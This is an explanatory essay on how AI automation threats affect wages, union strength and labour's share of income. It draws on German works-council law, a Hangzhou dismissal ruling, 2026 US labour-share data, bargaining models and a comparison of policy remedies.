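German employees can have a say through a works council, an elected body that is separate from any union. The employer must inform the council in good time of plans to use AI and discuss how they would affect staff. Since 2021, the law has treated an outside expert as necessary when a council has to assess an AI system, and the employer normally pays. To use software that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, the employer needs the council's consent or a ruling from a conciliation board. When a larger employer plans a change that would seriously harm many of its staff, the council cannot veto the change but can force the employer to agree to compensation.

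Such compensation can stop a threat from lowering pay. In the example from bargaining theory, a machine worth 35 to the firm lowered the wage from 70 to 65. If the firm must also pay 6 in compensation to replace the worker, the machine is worth only 29 to it. That is less than the 30 the firm can get by bargaining, so under the outside-option principle the machine no longer affects the wage. The council's right to information would also make it harder for the firm to bluff with a machine that does not work, though it would make the threat more convincing if the machine does work.

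These rights have limits. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg ruled that a company did not need its works council's consent to let staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the company could not see what they did there. Fewer than half of private-sector employees in Germany have a works council. The Siemens workers had a council and a strong union in 2004, but they still gave up an eighth of their hourly pay, because moving to Hungary would have been cheaper for the company even after paying compensation.

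### The Hangzhou ruling on dismissals

Chinese courts sided with a worker who had to choose between a pay cut and dismissal because AI had taken over the job. The worker, surnamed Zhou, joined a technology company in November 2022 and checked the quality of AI models' answers for 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. When language models took over this task, the company offered Zhou a lower position at 15,000 yuan. Zhou refused, and the company ended the contract and offered 311,695 yuan, about a year's pay. Zhou won in arbitration, and the company then lost in a district court and again on appeal, according to eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026).

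Chinese law allows an employer to end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances," such as a merger or relocation. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court decided that replacing a worker with AI was not such a change, and that a job with a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable alternative. An arbitration panel in Beijing had ruled similarly in a case, published in December 2025, about a worker who collected map data. It reasoned that the company had chosen to adopt AI to compete, so it could not pass the risk of that choice on to its employees. In a separate statement reported by Fortune (2026), the Hangzhou court said companies cannot unilaterally dismiss people or cut their pay because of technological progress.

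Zhou's employer had already adopted the technology, so the case does not show a threat lowering pay in advance. But the ruling could make later threats less convincing, because an employer that says "accept 15,000 yuan or we will replace you" now risks losing a lawsuit. That risk adds to the expected cost of replacing workers, as compensation does in Germany. The court published the ruling as a model case shortly before International Workers' Day, evidently to influence other employers, though such cases guide Chinese judges without strictly binding them.

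The ruling protects workers' existing pay, but it does not entitle anyone to a raise or stop a company from leaving jobs empty when people resign. The court also indicated that downsizing or operating difficulties might have justified a dismissal, so a company in real trouble can still cut staff, and a healthy one has an incentive to look for evidence of difficulties in its accounts. The ruling does not protect young people applying for their first job. Employers may hire fewer people whom AI can later replace if they expect difficulty dismissing them.

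## Political consequences: labour's share, organization and concentrated power

An employer gains less from threatening to automate where the law requires compensation, as in Germany, or where courts reject AI as a reason for dismissal, as in Hangzhou. Employers and unions both try to influence such rules, so threats that weaken unions could also weaken political support for those protections.

According to this argument, threats to automate lower wages or weaken unions, and the income that workers lose goes to owners. Organized labour then has less money, fewer members and fewer votes to offer politicians. Employers therefore meet less resistance when lawmakers write the rules, and the new rules make the next threat more effective.

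### How much evidence supports each step

There is some evidence that threats lower wages and weaken unions, but the measured effects are small. In Denmark, for example, the growing threat of offshoring lowered union membership within firms by less than half a percentage point over 18 years. If a threat leads an insurer to pay its claims handlers less, and the insurer sells as much as before, the difference becomes profit unless competitors force it to lower its prices.

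A union loses more money when members leave than when their pay falls. Suppose the 200 handlers earn $850 a week and pay 1.5% of it in dues, which brings in about $133,000 a year. If the threat of automation lowers their pay to $770, the union loses about $12,000 a year. If 50 handlers also stop paying dues, it loses another $30,000 a year. The insurer gains $832,000 a year from the lower pay and could spend some of it on lobbying.

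"Right-to-work" laws, which let American workers benefit from a union contract without paying for it, provide good evidence that weaker unions change politics. James Feigenbaum, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Vanessa Williamson compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders and found that these laws lowered the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 3.5 percentage points and turnout by 2 to 3 points. Unions also gave less to Democratic candidates, fewer working-class people served in legislatures, and state policy became more conservative. The change in policy is weaker evidence than the change in votes, because politicians who pass a right-to-work law probably want other laws that favour employers too. Right-to-work laws also cut union funding directly, unlike a manager's forecast about AI.

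The last step follows from bargaining theory. In the earlier German compensation example, abolishing the payment would lower the wage from 70 to 65. But nobody has shown that a legislature abolished such a rule because automation threats had weakened the unions defending it, so the step is conjecture as part of this chain.

Even if every step is right, pay would spiral downward only if each loss led to another at least as large. Suppose threats first lower pay by 3%, and each loss leads, through politics, to a further loss a tenth as large. The total loss is then 3% divided by 0.9, or about 3.3%. If voters instead react by strengthening workers' rights, so that each change leads to an opposite change half as large, the total loss is only 2%. Nobody has measured how large this political response is, or even established whether it adds to the loss.

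### Why a threat leaves nothing to compensate workers with

A threat that lowers wages without changing output only moves income from workers to employers. The table extends the example from bargaining theory, in which a worker produces 100 and earns 70.

| | Output | Wage | Firm's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| After a threat that nobody carries out | 100 | 65 | 35 |
| After automation that raises output but lowers the wage | 110 | 65 | 45 |

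In the last row, the government could take 5 from the firm, return it to the worker, and leave the firm 10 better off than before. If the firm only threatened to automate, returning the 5 would take away its entire gain. If administering the tax and the payment then used up a tenth of the money, the worker would get back only 4.5, leaving the two sides together 0.5 worse off than before the threat. A firm that gains from rising output can afford to share some of that gain to win over opponents, while a firm that gains only by paying its workers less has reason to resist any compensation.

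The example assumes that the threat has no effect on output. Output could rise if lower wages led firms to hire more people, or fall if frightened staff worked less willingly.

Wages can rise even as the labour share, the portion of national income that goes to workers, falls. The average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker, so it rises if output grows enough to offset the smaller share. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that automation that reduces the US labour share by 1% would raise wages by about 2.4%. For a worker who produces 100 and earns 70, the share would fall from 70% to 69.3%, but output would rise to about 103.4, so the wage would be about 71.7. They also attribute about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share.

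These figures are fragile because, in Autor and Kausik's formula, the effect on wages depends on the logarithm of capital per hour of work. Counting capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars could change the result, and perhaps even its sign. Their theory also assumes competitive markets. They say that if owners raise their share by exercising market power or taking workers' rents, wages should fall, with no offsetting gain. An automation threat that lowers pay by improving the employer's bargaining position is one such case.

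When AI raises output, it is possible in principle to compensate the workers who lose from it. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which AI lowers the wages of workers it can replace, while the wages of people who help build it rise faster than output. A tax on the people who help build AI can keep replaceable workers at their old standard of living. The necessary tax rate rises at first, as replaceable workers' wages fall, and later declines because the people being taxed have become so much richer. If the threat of automation lowers wages years before AI raises output, workers lose pay before there are any such gains to tax.

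### Labour's share in 2026

Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department figures in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The year is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which employees received less than half.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a different measure of labour's share, which covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate for the work of the self-employed. This measure fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). It fell again in the next quarter, to its lowest level, 52.8% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Over the year to the third quarter, it fell by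 1.6%, or a little under one percentage point (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm Business Sector*, 2026).

Total income was growing quickly, but workers' pay did not keep up. Real gross domestic income grew at an annual rate of 4.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and corporate profits rose by $206 billion after rising by $384 billion in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Adjusted for consumer prices, hourly compensation was 0.1% lower in the second quarter than a year earlier (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

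Flat pay and rising profits are consistent with a threat effect, and Phillips describes labour's bargaining position as much worse than it was five years ago. But most of the fall in labour's share came before generative AI. The Bureau's measure was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, and Phillips shows that it has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. So at least 7 of the 11 points lost since 2000 were already gone about a decade before ChatGPT.

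A rough calculation shows how much the threat of AI could have added to the fall in labour's share. Azar and colleagues found that starting pay in exposed occupations fell by about 3% at workplaces where nobody listed an AI skill. If all of that was a threat effect, it applied to everyone in those occupations, and they earn a third of all pay, total pay would be 1% lower and labour's share about half a percentage point lower. Under these generous assumptions, the threat would explain about half of the fall over the last year but only about a twentieth of the fall since 2000.

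### Other explanations for the fall

Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers argued in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* (2020) that American workers lost bargaining power because of weaker unions, greater pressure from shareholders and a lower real minimum wage. They estimated that workers' rents fell from about 12% of the net output of non-financial companies in the early 1980s to about 6% in the 2010s. They thought this explained the economy better than growing monopoly power, partly because unemployment had fallen without setting off inflation. An automation threat would be another way for workers to lose power, but the paper's data end before generative AI.

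Automation itself can lower labour's share by giving machines a larger part in production, but output per worker should then rise where firms install the machines. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the economist Gregory Daco, who thinks the recent productivity gains predate AI. S&P Global (2026) cites others who consider AI a leading cause of the lower labour share since the pandemic. Daco and the others may be describing different things, since companies can earn large profits from building AI before its users become more productive.

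Market concentration is a third explanation. In earlier research, Autor and four other economists found that labour's share had fallen mainly because sales moved to very large, profitable firms that spend little of their revenue on wages, while the share at a typical firm had changed much less. This counts against employers' threats as the main cause, because threats should lower labour's share within ordinary firms, including ones that are not growing.

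Profits from the AI build-out can also lower labour's share without reducing anyone's pay. Suppose national income is 100 and workers receive 53. If chip makers and data-centre owners then earn 2 more in profit, and nothing else changes, labour's share falls to 52%. That drop is as large as the decline over the past year. To find a threat effect, researchers would have to exclude these companies and follow labour's share at firms that neither sell AI nor use it.

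### Employers or the suppliers of AI?

If the insurer uses the threat of automation to pay its handlers less but never automates, it keeps the savings and the software vendor earns nothing. Threats therefore spread the gains among employers of all kinds, including small ones. Once employers adopt the technology, part of the gain goes to vendors, and a few of them could end up with most of it.

A dominant vendor can protect workers from their employer's threats by charging a high fee for the software that would replace them. Suppose the software would earn the insurer 45 per handler before the vendor's fee. If a single vendor charges 20, because other customers will pay that much, the software is worth 25 to the insurer. That is less than the 30 it gets by bargaining with the handler, so under the outside-option principle the wage stays at 70. If competition between vendors cuts the fee to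 10, the software is worth 35 and the wage falls to 65.

In Jackson and Kanik's model, a monopoly supplier of AI charges more than competing suppliers would, so employers adopt it more slowly and the wages of replaceable workers fall less, but total output is also lower. Early in adoption, the supplier's profits are too small to compensate the replaceable workers, so the government has to tax the workers who gain as well as the profits. Later, the profits are large enough to pay for the compensation alone.

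In a November 2026 speech, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that competition could turn AI into "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity," with widely shared gains, or that a handful of companies could capture most of the gains, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). IANS's *US* (2026) reports that he also thought the outcome would depend on workers' bargaining power, and that competition had so far kept access to AI fairly broad. Cheap AI helps small businesses and customers, but it also gives every employer a cheaper alternative to its staff. Competition policy can therefore limit the power of AI companies while making employers' threats to automate more credible.

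The gains go to a narrow group in either case. Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, said in early 2026 that the early gains from AI were going to the owners of models, data and infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reports the remark and notes that the poorer half of Americans own about 1% of stock market wealth. If the insurer's shares rise because it pays its handlers less, few of the handlers will get much of the money back as shareholders.

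### Withholding work as a check on power

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue that governments and companies serve human interests partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, the people in charge will have less reason to respond to everyone else, even if elections continue. They also expect losses of influence to reinforce one another, because those who gain economic power can use it to shape politics and culture. They warn that humanity could permanently lose control of its institutions this way, without any sudden seizure of power.

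Workers have sometimes stopped a government by refusing to work. In March 1920, soldiers and nationalist politicians who had seized power in Berlin gave up within days, after workers held a general strike and many civil servants refused to follow their orders. A government is harder to stop when it has an alternative to the strikers' labour. Before the British miners' strike of 1984, the government had built up large stocks of coal at power stations. The miners stayed out for almost a year, but the electricity supply continued and they went back to work without an agreement. Claims software that keeps working through a strike would protect an insurer in roughly the same way.

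Autor and Kausik draw a related comparison with mineral-rich countries, many of which have low labour shares, great inequality and poor records of democratic freedom. Norway is an exception. It was already a democracy when it found oil, so its institutions could decide who would benefit, and it invests its oil profits in a public fund. This suggests that rules and organizations that exist before AI replaces many workers may matter more than ones people try to build afterwards, though one country is weak evidence.

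The threat of replacement affects this check differently from replacement itself. Handlers who accept less because they fear software could still stop the insurer's work, since the software hasn't been deployed. They have lost the confidence to use their power, and a union might restore that confidence. Once software settles the claims, a strike achieves little however confident they are. *Gradual Disempowerment* is mainly about replacement. Threats would contribute to replacement if they weakened unions while a strike could still win limits on automation, as the dockworkers' strike did in 2024. This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it.

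### What could break the chain

Competition for workers limits what an employer can gain from the threat of automation. If one insurer uses the threat to cut its handlers' pay from 70 to 65, a rival that needs staff can offer 67 and hire the best of them. This protection is weaker if the rival has stopped hiring because of the same automation forecast.

Firms competing for customers pass on some of the gain as lower prices. Suppose every firm lowers wages from 70 to 65 and cuts its prices by 5% as a result. Workers can then buy with 65 what used to cost 68.4, so they recover more than two-thirds of their loss. If only the insurer's handlers take a pay cut, they gain little from cheaper insurance because other people buy most of it.

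Voters can also react without unions. Reuters reports that a backlash against the rapid AI build-out helped decide the US midterm elections of November 2026. This is the best evidence against the idea that lawmakers will face less resistance. But people can oppose the build-out for reasons that have little to do with pay, and a limit on new data centres would not give a claims handler more bargaining power. In experiments, too, news about automation often raised support for restricting the technology more than support for ordinary redistribution.

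Threatened workers may organize instead of giving up, as some Americans in the experiments were inclined to do. Unions can also grow in work that is hard to automate, like health care. That growth could preserve organized labour's political influence even if office workers lose theirs. But nurses and claims handlers may want different laws, so a labour movement of mostly care workers might not prioritize rules on office automation.

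### How automation can hurt the firms that choose it

*The AI Layoff Trap* shows how owners and workers could both lose once firms start replacing people, contrary to the second step of the argument, which assumes that owners gain what workers lose. A firm that automates a job saves money, but the worker it dismisses then spends less, and most of that lost spending would have gone to other firms. Each firm therefore gets the full saving from its own automation but bears only a small part of the lost sales.

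Suppose seven identical firms compete. A worker costs 100 and software that does the same job costs 30, so automating a job saves 70. A dismissed worker recovers 30% of the lost income through a new job or benefits, and so is left with 70 less to spend. Workers spend half of their income on what these firms sell, so each dismissal reduces the seven firms' combined revenue by 35, but the firm that dismissed the worker loses only 5 of that. The easiest jobs cost almost nothing to convert to software, and the cost rises steadily to 100 for the hardest.

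Each firm automates until converting the next job would cost 65, which is the saving of 70 minus the firm's own lost revenue of 5, so it replaces 65% of its workers. If the firms could decide together, they would subtract the full revenue loss of 35 across all of them and stop at 35%.

| Share of jobs automated | Change in profit per original worker | Average income per original worker |
|---|---|---|
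| None | 0 | 100 |
| 35%, best for the firms together | +6.1 | 75.5 |
| 65%, what each firm chooses | +1.6 | 54.5 |

The firms can't prevent excessive automation by promising restraint, because each is better off automating regardless of what the others do. More competitors make the problem worse, since each then bears a smaller share of the lost revenue. A single firm with no competitors would stop automating at 35%. If dismissed workers soon found better-paid jobs, their spending would rise, and firms would automate too little.

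The model leaves out much that could keep demand up. In its basic version, owners spend nothing on what these firms sell. Later versions let owners spend some of their income and let wages adjust, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the actual economy, spending on AI also adds to demand. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, investment helped US output grow at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The trap is therefore a possible result of very fast replacement, but it isn't visible in recent growth figures yet.

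Threats alone would not create the same trap under these assumptions. If all seven firms used a threat to lower pay by 5, each worker would spend 2.5 less on the firms' products, so the firms would gain less than they expected but would still gain. If lower pay also made software less attractive, successful threats could reduce the number of dismissals.

### Four remedies compared

Proposed remedies act on different parts of a wage negotiation. The table applies Nash's formula to the earlier example, in which a worker produces 100 and has an outside option of 40. The wage was 70 and fell to 65 once the firm had the option of using a machine worth 10 to it.

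| Remedy | What changes | New wage |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure shows that the machine is useless | Its value to the firm falls to 0 | 70 |
| Disclosure shows that it works better than expected | Its value rises to 20 | 60 |
| Stronger bargaining rights | The worker's share of the surplus rises from 50% to 60% | 70 |
| Higher unemployment benefits | The worker's outside option rises to 50 | 70 |
| Basic income of 10 for everyone | Nothing, because the worker gets it with or without a deal | 65, plus the 10 |
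| Automation tax of 10 | The machine's value to the firm falls to 0 | 70 |

In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had dismissed, retrained or chosen not to replace because of AI. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers announcing mass layoffs whether automation was a reason, and early counts found no employer that had said it was.

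Accurate reports of AI layoffs would help workers judge whether a threat to automate is a bluff. The main objection is that an employer whose threat succeeds has no layoffs to report, because it gives smaller raises and keeps its staff. A law aimed at threats would have to cover what employers say in pay talks, or give unions access to the results of software trials, which companies would resist on the grounds that it would reveal business secrets.

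The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (November 2026), published with a research arm of the AFL-CIO union federation and other groups, argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs and need unions to win protection. It recommends measures such as the PRO Act, a bill that would fine employers who break labour law, ban compulsory anti-union meetings and provide for arbitration when talks on a first contract fail. The House of Representatives passed versions of the bill in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate did not. An earlier Economic Policy Institute discussion (2026) argued that AI threatens workers because employers already have too much power, so the best AI policy is to strengthen workers' position.

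This remedy acts directly on the first and third steps, by protecting both pay and union membership. But higher pay gives employers more reason to automate, as research on minimum wages and robots suggests. The new rights would also do little for the great majority of private-sector workers, who have no union, unless many of them organized quickly.

**Income support.** Unemployment benefits improve the worker's outside option, so they can raise the wages even of people who never claim them. If the benefit persuades a handler to hold out for 70 and the insurer agrees, the government pays nothing. A basic income doesn't raise wages in the formula, though workers could save some of it to help them through a strike. It also doesn't change how many jobs firms automate in *The AI Layoff Trap*, because a firm receives the extra spending whether or not it dismisses anyone.

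Benefits that are too generous can cause the replacement they were meant to protect against. If the machine is worth 35 to the firm and benefits raise the worker's outside option to 70, no wage satisfies both sides, because together they would need 105 and the worker produces only 100. The firm then automates, and the government has to pay the benefit after all.

**Automation taxes.** In *The AI Layoff Trap*, only one of six remedies, a tax on each automated job, fully solves the problem. In the example with seven firms, the right tax is 30, which equals the revenue a firm's competitors lose when it automates a job. Each firm would then stop automating at 35% of jobs. An ordinary tax on profits would change nothing, because the level of automation that maximizes profit before tax also maximizes it after tax.

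*Automation, Artificial Intelligence, and Labor Market Power* (Balmaceda, 2025) is less favourable to a tax on automation. In its model, workers prefer some employers to others for reasons besides pay, which lets employers pay them less than they contribute. Employers automate more jobs than is efficient, and a tax can correct this. But the tax also lowers the wages of people who keep their jobs and distorts the use of generative AI that would have helped them. The basic model in *The AI Layoff Trap* holds wages fixed, so it excludes any such wage loss.

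Balmaceda also finds that employers with more power over wages automate less, because they save less by replacing workers who are already low-paid. Some American data fit this. Companies that install robots were less common in areas where a few employers accounted for most job vacancies. A one-standard-deviation rise in concentration was associated with a 5 to 7.5 percentage point lower chance of finding one, though other differences between the areas may explain this. If Balmaceda's explanation is right, an automation tax would matter least to the employers with the most power over pay.

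An automation tax can weaken an employer's threat to automate by making the machine less attractive, and nobody pays the tax if the threat is never carried out. But the same tax applies to machines that would raise output, so one large enough to stop every threat could also prevent the automation that raised output from 100 to 110 and left enough to compensate the worker. Officials would also have to decide whether an insurer that buys claims software has automated a job or given its claims handlers a better tool. Jackson and Kanik would avoid both problems by taxing the people who gain from AI instead of the technology, but it would be hard to identify and compensate a handler who accepted a lower raise because of a forecast.
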